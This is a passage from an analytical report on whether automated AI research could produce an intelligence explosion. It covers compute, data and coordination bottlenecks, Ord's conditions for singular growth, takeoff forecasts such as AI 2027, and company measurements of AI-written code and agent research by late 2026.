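Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived how σ affects acceleration once AI can replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed a higher threshold, which depends on compute's share of research effort. With that share at two thirds, this adjustment cut Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r to about a third of their original values. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling, and progress can accelerate without end only if ideas become easier to find as the field advances. If ideas did become easier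 to find, a fixed number of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, so they could see how much the companies increased compute per employee in response. On this measure σ is 2.58, which means labour and compute are strong substitutes.

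Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

The two answers differ because the largest models were growing. A unit of compute became cheaper, but a full-size experiment needed so many more units that its price rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If small experiments are good enough, companies were buying more of something that had become cheap, as one would expect with substitutes. If experiments have to keep up with the largest models, companies were spending more on something that had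 become expensive, which suggests they could not do without it. More efficient algorithms don't remove the problem in this second case, because they reduce the cost of experiments and of the largest training runs in the same proportion.

The data are too weak to establish which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that their lower estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The higher estimate is also sensitive to the data and method used. It drops to 1.49 in data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. A value below 1 would imply complements, but the 0.89 estimate is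 too imprecise to be distinguished from 1.

The best reply to the pessimistic reading is that researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If they can learn as much from a run one thousandth of full size as from a full-size run, the same chips support a thousand times as many useful experiments. A single improvement in extrapolation would raise that number only once, but artificial researchers who kept getting better at it would keep raising the number. Chan and colleagues point out that people already make useful predictions from very small runs. They also accept that researchers may learn little from small runs about what works at ever larger scales, and they leave the question open.

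Newer evidence from inside Anthropic supports both sides. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. If a company's largest training runs grow slowly while its total compute keeps growing, it can run more full-size experiments every year, contrary to what Whitfill and Wu assumed. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may need fewer chips for its final training runs than outsiders thought, but still need a great many for the research that determines how to do those runs.

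Growth in research compute can also make AI's own contribution look larger than it is. The evaluator METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, and that accounting for the extra compute brings AI's share below 50%. The calculation uses an equation in which ten times as much labour on the same chips makes progress about 3.5 times faster, which is still a large speed-up but much smaller than the increase in labour.

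A fixed stock of chips would be a further obstacle if the best new methods help only in very large training runs. Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts this objection in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) but thinks it has little effect on estimates of r. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations and the next year's model with three times as many. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. When tested with only the first year's compute, they are 2.5 times as efficient.

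Davidson guesses that companies make such comparisons every few months, so compute grows less between them and the distortion is smaller. With yearly comparisons, as in the example, the correction would lower the measured growth rate by about a quarter, enough to take an r of 1.2 down to 0.9. Davidson wants companies to publish the figures needed to check this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company allocates its compute, but one company's snapshot cannot show how labour and compute trade off over time.

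### Data and feedback

A shortage of training data could also slow the acceleration. Chan and colleagues report that, from about 2028, new text will probably appear on the internet too slowly to keep AI improving even at its present pace. The other traditional source is expert demonstrations, but people may struggle to produce useful ones for a system that is already better than they are.

Data has mattered a great deal so far. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure, and they tested the models on fairly easy benchmarks, so the balance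 could differ in leading systems.

If progress depends as heavily on data as this result suggests, a shortage would slow it. But much of the improvement came from better ways of selecting, extracting and filtering text, and AI systems could do that work too. A company can therefore keep improving its data for some time after it stops finding much new text.

The more important way around the shortage is for models to produce their own training material. They already do this in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check their attempts. AI research has some of the same advantages, since an agent can change a training method and test whether the results improve.

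Feedback comes much more slowly in fields that depend on the physical world. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, a blog post, describes a startup called Capable that built a laboratory to go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours, and kept veterinarians on standby to save time. Only one of the laboratory's six modules, drug design, involves AI. The others include rapid synthesis, quality control, and tests on cells and mice. Even this unusually fast laboratory allows only one round of feedback a day, and a test on mice does not establish that a drug works in people.

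In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson argues that neither a data shortage nor AI that excels in the laboratory but not in the real world would stop a software intelligence explosion. This is plausible for the loop itself, which needs systems that are good at AI research but not necessarily at biology. Progress might then be very rapid in what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities and much slower elsewhere.

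However, only some AI research can be checked quickly. An agent can soon measure whether a small model has improved on a benchmark, but it takes much longer to learn whether the change still helps at full size, or whether a research direction was worth a year's effort. If training on quick tests doesn't also improve agents' judgement on these slower questions, a shortage of training data could hold back the part of AI research that companies most need to automate.

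### Tasks that only people can do

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI does 90 of them a hundred times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 54 minutes, but the other ten stay as they were, so the whole project takes 10.9 hours and goes about nine times faster. This is Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 90% of the work on a project 100 times faster, the whole project goes 9.2 times faster. Making that part 1,000 times faster raises the total only to 9.9, and no speed can take it past ten, because the other 10% still takes as long as before. If AI instead does 99% of the work 100 times faster, the project goes 50 times faster. Once AI is very fast, then, the share of the work people still have to do matters much more than how quickly AI does the rest.

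Several economists have built the same idea into models of whole economies. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews this work, including a 2017 model by Aghion and colleagues. In that model, automated research could in principle make growth infinite, but the sectors hardest to improve keep it bounded. Charles Jones calls such sectors "weak links".

How much a bottleneck slows research depends on whether more of something else can make up for it. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by Benjamin Jones, models AI's effect on research using the strength of bottlenecks, the share of tasks AI performs, and how productive it is at them. Amdahl's law assumes that bottlenecks are as strong as possible, so the project needs the same ten hours of human work however fast everything else becomes. In practice, a laboratory might run many more experiments so that a person has to choose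 between ideas less often.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) allows for some substitution between tasks. Using its value for how well one task can replace another, research output could rise about 370-fold before reaching a ceiling if 10% of tasks were reserved for people. Amdahl's law puts that ceiling at tenfold. Nobody has measured how well tasks substitute for one another in AI research precisely enough to say which figure is closer to the truth.

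The share of human-only tasks also need not stay fixed. If it falls from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the ceiling in Amdahl's law rises from 10 to 20 and then to 40. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, show that growth can become explosive despite such tasks under two conditions:

- Two feedback loops must together be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In one, advances in one research sector help the others. In the other, higher economic output pays for more research.
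- The automation of tasks must advance fast enough, so that the remaining human work keeps shrinking before it can bring growth down.

In one simulation with software research fully automated and 5% of research in other sectors automated, growth became infinite within six years. The infinity is a feature of the equations. The model also lets hardware and investment grow along with software, so it does not describe an explosion inside one data centre. Because the simulation starts with software research fully automated, it cannot show whether a laboratory would manage to automate the last few tasks that humans do.

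Tadepalli considers the case where chips and staff stay fixed. AI never automates every task in this model, but progress can still accelerate if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the amount of AI labour that the same chips supply and the ceiling set by human-only tasks. If only the AI labour grows, people become the bottleneck, and if only the range of automated tasks grows, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

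Tadepalli estimates from recent trends that a doubling of effort doubles the AI labour supply 1.07 times, just above the threshold, and doubles the human-task ceiling 3.45 times. The 95% intervals are 0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22, so both conditions could fail. Progress accelerated without end in 49% of simulations, and the labour supply was the tighter constraint in 80%.

On these figures, human-only tasks are less of an obstacle than they might seem. But Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to infer how quickly those tasks are disappearing, and the time horizons come from software and research tasks with measured completion times. Deciding which problems deserve attention is harder to test this way, and if AI is slower to learn it, the 3.45 is too high. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so a shortage of that compute would make an explosion less likely than 49%.

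### Work that has to be done in order

Even a fully automated laboratory with plenty of chips would have to wait for its training runs, which can take three months or more. If every improvement required a new three-month run, the laboratory could complete about four rounds of improvement a year, however many researchers it had. To fit five years of progress into one, each round would have to produce fifteen months' worth.

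Chan and colleagues describe two ways around this. A company can keep improving the same model through post-training instead of starting again, or it can use more efficient training methods to reach a given capability sooner. A method ten times as efficient would cut a 90-day run to nine days, though a company under competitive pressure might prefer to use all 90 days to train a more capable model. They don't know how far either approach can go.

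The economist Phil Trammell makes a more general argument in his paper "The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D" and in a shorter article (Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). A manufacturer that doubles all its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by duplicating what it already does. A laboratory that doubles all its inputs may not double its discoveries, because discovering the same algorithm twice is no better than discovering it once. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

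The growth equation used to estimate r allows for some duplicated effort, but every doubling of the workforce still raises the pace of progress by the same percentage, however large the workforce already is. Trammell thinks this cannot be right. He imagines a robot factory that tries to double its productivity in ten minutes by hiring engineers. No number of engineers could do it with today's tools, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

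AI research has the same difficulty in two forms. First, training runs and experiments contain long chains of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. More chips allow more experiments at once, but they do not speed up each chain as faster chips would. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and spread themselves over promising directions. Trammell calls tools that help with this "parallelization technology", such as a good simulator of the robot factory or Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents.

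What happens after full automation depends on how quickly these tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, they are not a bottleneck, and the usual analysis based on r still applies. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. An r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion in Trammell's model.

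Artificial researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. They can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell thinks switching to them could bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

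Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he objects to forecasts of its timing that leave out a quantity hardly anyone has studied. To measure it, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and recording how much they achieve in a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what point extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools move that point. Outsiders could run this test, but AI companies hold much of the other evidence needed to settle how serious these limits are.

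| Limit | It would be decisive if | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, and researchers cannot learn to extrapolate from smaller ones | Yearly company figures for staff, experiment compute and training compute; tests of new methods at the previous year's scale |
| Data | Training on quickly checkable tasks does not improve research judgement, and feedback on that judgement stays slow | Whether models trained on checkable tasks also get better at predicting which ideas will work at full size |
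| Human-only tasks | The share of research that needs people stops shrinking while it is still large enough to set the pace | The share of tasks people still do, and how long projects wait for them |
| Sequential work | Coordination tools improve too slowly, or each round of progress still needs months of training | Results from agent groups of different sizes on one problem; the length of training runs and the gains from post-training between them |

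## How fast an explosion could go and where it would stop

Shortages of chips, data or human labour might only limit the speed of an explosion, or they might end it after a few months. Forecasts of speed and duration start from a few growth curves that look similar at first but differ enormously later.

### Exponential, super-exponential and singular growth

Suppose a measure of AI capability stands at 1 today and reaches 2 in two years. Under exponential growth, every later doubling also takes two years. Under super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising. For example, the measure could double in the first two years, grow fourfold in the next two, and eightfold in the two after that. Under singular growth, the measure reaches infinity at a finite date, as it would if each doubling took half as long as the one before.

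| Years from now | Exponential | Super-exponential | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 40 |
| 3.99 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 400 |
| 10 | 32 | about 33,000 | no value after year 4 |

The growth equation behind the 17-month example cannot produce the middle curve. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, that equation reduces to

dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

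Growth is exponential if p is exactly 1, but reaches infinity at a finite date if p is even slightly higher. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that this sharp divide comes from the formula. If A log A replaces A^p, growth is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date. That form would fit if A counted artificial researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their total number, because they learned a little from each other. Ord admits that few equations of this type behave this way, but finds that this changes once he accounts for AI progress coming in steps.

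### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model is a simple case of singular growth. Computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Then AI takes over the research, running on the computers it is improving. After the first doubling the artificial researchers work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

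After twenty doublings the computers are a million times faster, and the twenty-first doubling takes one minute, starting two minutes before the end of the fourth year. No chip factory could switch to a new design in a minute, and faster thinking would not remove the need for more money, more labour and more physical steps. Physics also limits how fast a computer can be. Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models believes in the infinity. They expect the equation to fail before that date, much as exponential growth describes the start of an epidemic but not its end. The model can still be useful if it describes a large part of the growth better than an exponential does.

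The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the argument works even if the rounds don't halve in length each time. If the second generation of machines is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times and the fourth sixteen times, the rounds take two years, six months, under three months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into about 3.3 years. If those generations are only two, three and four times as fast as the first, the rounds take two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on, and their total length has no limit, even though the rounds still shrink towards zero.

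### Why the length of a round matters

Ord calls the time taken by one round of the feedback loop, from one model to its successor, the generation time.

Suppose each generation of models takes three months to develop and, to be absurdly generous, each model's capability is the square of its predecessor's. Starting from 10, capability reaches 100, then 10,000, then 10⁸, and then 10¹⁶ at the end of the first year. This growth is super-exponential, but capability stays finite because a year has room for only four rounds, each with a finite improvement. The same is true for any other finite rate of improvement, and for shorter rounds as long as they have a minimum length above zero.

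Ord's theorem states what singular growth requires. Let Tₙ be the time taken by round n, and ΔAₙ the capability gained in it. Growth is singular if both of these conditions hold, and only then:

- **ΣTₙ is finite.** The rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a limited time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
- **ΣΔAₙ is infinite.** The gains may shrink from round to round, but together they must eventually exceed any fixed level. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

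Growth that narrowly misses one condition isn't singular, however far it exceeds the other. In one of Ord's examples, the generation time falls as 1/n and each round multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then to a number with more than 600 digits. This growth isn't singular, because the rounds don't shorten quite fast enough. In another example, the generation time falls as 1/n^1.01 and round n adds only 1/n to capability. That growth is singular, although the first thousand rounds add less than 8 in total. The first process would be far more dramatic to live through, so whether growth is singular is a poor guide to how much trouble it would cause.

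The theorem also shows that a short record of rising growth rates establishes little. Ord imagines a measure of capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability is about 310 times its starting value after a year, but it never reaches infinity. The same three readings would also fit a process that levels off in the fourth month, or a singular one. Both of the theorem's conditions concern the entire future of the process, which no finite set of measurements covers. Estimates of r have the same limitation. Ord would count returns above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion, but those returns can change as software improves.

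Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops already take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting the program that connects it to its tools. But an agent that keeps rewriting that program while the underlying model stays the same will soon run out of useful changes. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Ord would therefore expect a strong feedback loop to produce super-exponential growth without a singularity.

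### The choice of scale

Whether progress looks explosive depends partly on the units. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every five years, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent improve about tenfold every five years, which is exponential growth. Ord sees no obvious reason to call either measure more natural. This weakens Thorstad's argument that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in games such as chess.

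A logarithmic scale can make super-exponential growth look ordinary, but it can't remove a singularity, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. Other changes of scale can remove one, such as measuring a system's accuracy instead of the average interval between its failures. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails about once in a hundred tasks, and at 99.9% it fails about once in a thousand. At 100%, the average interval is infinite, but the system has only stopped making mistakes on that kind of task.

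METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, behaves somewhat like the interval between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon could handle the kinds of computer work in the test at any length. But it might still be worse than people at learning on the job, learning from few examples or having original ideas. It might also use far more compute than a better system would need.

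This problem affects forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, built a model that extrapolates time horizons to predict when AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) assumes that horizons will eventually reach infinity, because AI will one day outperform people on tasks of every length. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the one parameter that controls the curve's upward bend could move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding. It now gives most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. These estimates depend less on the shape of the curve, but the speedup is harder to measure.

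### Ceilings and phases

An intelligence explosion could stop at any of several limits. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system. The energy and matter within reach set a lower limit, and silicon chips and neural networks set lower ones still. Training data may contain too little about some subjects for any system to master them. Progress could also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started the process.

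Ord warns against assuming that an explosion would stop only at the highest of these ceilings. Writers who assume that often describe the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. If the ceiling depends on the chip type, the learning method or the data, two explosions could end at different levels, and a later change of method could start progress again.

A limit on speed works differently from a limit on height. If rounds cannot become shorter than some minimum, and each multiplies capability by the same factor, growth settles into a very fast exponential. Ord finds this plausible and describes the following phases:

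1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. Capability nears a ceiling, the gains shrink, and the curve flattens.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each round doubles capability and that automation shortens the rounds from 12 months to 9, 6, 4, 3, 2 and finally 1. Those seven rounds take just over three years and make the systems 128 times as capable. At one month a round, capability would then grow about 4,000-fold in a year. But if the ceiling is a million times the starting level, only 13 doublings are left, and the fast phase lasts little more than a year. If the ceiling is a thousand times the starting level, the fast phase lasts about three months. Its length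 depends heavily on the distance to the ceiling, and there is hardly any evidence about that distance.

### Estimates of the size of the jump

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, from hardware and software together. The estimates depend on how much faster research becomes when AI takes it over, on the returns to research effort, and on how far software can improve.

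That last distance is the weakest part of the estimate. Davidson interviewed people about how AI could become more efficient than the human brain, asked them to guess the size of the gains, and had others review the results. He later agreed that it was fair to call the range too narrow, and that a wider one would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range should also include ceilings closer to today's systems, which would make small jumps more likely.

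*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind *AI 2027*, measures an intelligence explosion by what AI can do. It starts from a superhuman coder, a system that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human but much faster and more cheaply. It estimates how long people would need to get from there to superintelligence without AI's help, and then how much AI would speed up each stage. It assumes that training compute doesn't grow.

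| Milestone | Pace of software progress, compared with people alone | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 |

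The 19 years of work after the second milestone take about four months, because the pace rises from 25 to 250 times the human pace during that time. Altogether, more than a century of human work fits into about 13 months. These years are not comparable to those in Davidson and Houlden's result, which sounds far less extreme. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a fixed number of people working with fixed hardware as ideas get harder to find, whereas recent AI progress has benefited from rapidly growing staff and compute.

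The forecasters were also very uncertain. Their 80% interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100, and the interval for the 95-year gap ran from 2.4 years to a million years. They based the speed multipliers on surveys of AI researchers and on their own reasoning about systems nobody had built. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

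The AI Futures Project has replaced its 2025 forecast with a model that focuses on research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the 2025 forecast, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first took three months, all the later ones together would take only seven more. In the new model's median case, if only taste improved, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. Starting from the same three months, the first five would take about 22 months, and later ones would be slower still. Growing compute and better coding would shorten the doublings, and the new model still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the 2025 forecast's median.

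Lifland then adjusted the model's results for things it leaves out, including AI's effect on chip design and production. He gave a 30% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance of doing so in under three. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, he gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of about ten. He also warned against inferring the length of a takeoff from median dates. His medians for automated coding and for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything were about three years apart, but his median for the gap between them was only about 1.25 years. These figures can differ because both dates have long tails.

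In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to simulate the training run that has to happen before a company can benefit from better software. This made its forecast takeoffs somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely, as Ord's analysis of generation time would suggest. Brendan, one of the forecasters, also assumed a 25% chance that unknown sequential bottlenecks would stretch even the fastest takeoffs to at least six months. All these forecasts now describe what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible and no government slowed it.

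The same group estimates that AI progress since the scenario appeared has run at roughly 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The scenario has therefore been fairly accurate about the run-up, but this doesn't test its forecast of the takeoff. The evidence about the takeoff still comes from models whose most important inputs are guesses. In all of them, the takeoff could plausibly take either months or years, so they don't justify planning for only one of those.

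### A short burst and a long one

For a social planner, how long a speed-up lasts matters as much as how fast it goes. Suppose AI progress becomes ten times faster and a safety agency needs 18 months to write a rule. If the fast period lasts three months and progress then returns to its old pace, the agency will see three years and nine months of progress, measured at the old pace, while it writes. The first draft may be badly out of date, but the agency can revise it while AI progresses at a familiar speed. If the tenfold pace lasts five years, 15 years' worth of progress will happen before the rule is ready, and another 15 before the agency can finish a replacement.

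The response to a short burst therefore depends mostly on preparation, because there is little time to appoint people, negotiate powers or study systems of intermediate ability before stronger ones replace them. Ord counts losing the chance to learn from those intermediate systems among the main dangers of AI-accelerated research, and points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up could bring many of those dangers.

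Emergency measures would run out in a long speed-up, so institutions would have to work faster for years, or someone would have to slow the technology down. Lifland told AXRP that slower takeoffs feel less pressing because people can do something about them later. That makes sense for decisions that can wait, but the first three months of a five-year speed-up could look the same as a three-month burst. A planner would need emergency powers ready either way, with a date for reviewing them in case the speed-up continues.

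## How much AI research was done by AI at the end of 2026

By the end of 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and running many of the experiments. People still decided what to work on and which results to trust. The effect on the pace of AI progress is less clear. The evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which choose what to measure and what to publish.

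### Code and agent hours

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers 80% a conservative figure, because its tools cannot trace every line that Claude wrote and some of the remaining lines come from other programs. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

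These figures show who wrote the code, but not how much help Claude needed. Anthropic published a more direct measure in September, which Chan and colleagues cite. The share of research and engineering work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Even if that 26% had taken no time, the whole would have gone only about 1.35 times faster, by Amdahl's law. Any larger speed-up had to come from work that people and AI did together.

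OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the humans had worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

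eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure measures only how long agents run, and works out to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. If an engineer sets four agents on the same bug and three of them fail, all four count towards the total. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misread the figure as more than three days of research output for every human day.

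OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system needs a good deal of human help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

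Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code (covered by the news site Decrypt in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). This is compatible with Anthropic's 80% because the two companies measure different things. If an engineer corrects an agent twice and the agent then writes every line, Anthropic would count the code as Claude's, while Google would count the change as one that needed a person.

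### Running experiments and choosing them

AI is strongest at experiments that have a fixed goal and a clear score. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code for training a small model as much as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so nobody should expect real training runs to become 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code.

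In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents much more freedom and asked them to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The weak supervisor's own performance set the floor, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers set the ceiling. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97%. If the floor had been 60 points and the ceiling 80, the researchers would have reached about 65 and the agents more than 79.

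The agents designed all the experiments, which makes this stronger evidence of research ability than the speed test. But they worked for 800 hours in total, far longer than two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of compute. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and finding a problem that can be scored this clearly is much of the difficulty of research. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

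Anthropic tried to test that kind of judgement using real work sessions from early 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

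These were all moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so 64% does not mean that Claude had better judgement than Anthropic's staff. To check the judge, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A fair comparison would need a random sample of decisions. If one decision in ten were bad and both results held, the model would have the better idea about 24% of the time. Its improvement over five months is still notable, but an agent working alone would also have to avoid replacing good decisions with worse ones.

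METR found a similar difference between measurable tasks and judgement. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another such task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

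OpenAI's use of coding agents grew in every category of research work between January and August, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced. That share may understate their role in planning, since a decision about what to study next might take one sentence and the code for it might take thousands of lines. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

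### Longer and longer tasks

METR's time horizon is the longest record of how quickly AI's practical abilities have grown. METR tests models on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Kinniment and colleagues report that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and reached as much as 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

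By one estimate, the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time has recently been doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. In METR's original data, covering 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months, a little more than a threefold increase in a year. If the faster pace continued, by around September 2027 models would complete half of the tasks that take a person a full working month.

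The 27-hour figure is much less certain than the trend. METR has to know how long the tasks take people, and paying skilled people to spend days on a test is expensive. In the January version of the test, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

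No one has tested whether the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled. If they were, those tasks would look shorter than they really are, and the estimated doubling time would be wrong too. A larger problem for forecasting an intelligence explosion is that the tasks have checkable answers, and much of the work that people still do in AI research does not.

### Why more output is not the same as faster progress

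Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) suggested several reasons in a July note on the company's figures. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. It may also speed up the writing of low-stakes code more than twentyfold, but METR suggests that such code, which nobody would have written before, is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code.

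These effects can account for most of the increase. Suppose an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day now merges 800. If AI code is twice as long as it needs to be, those 800 lines are equivalent to 400 old ones. If half of those are low-stakes code worth a tenth as much, the day's output is worth 220 old lines, which is 2.2 times what the engineer produced before rather than 8 times.

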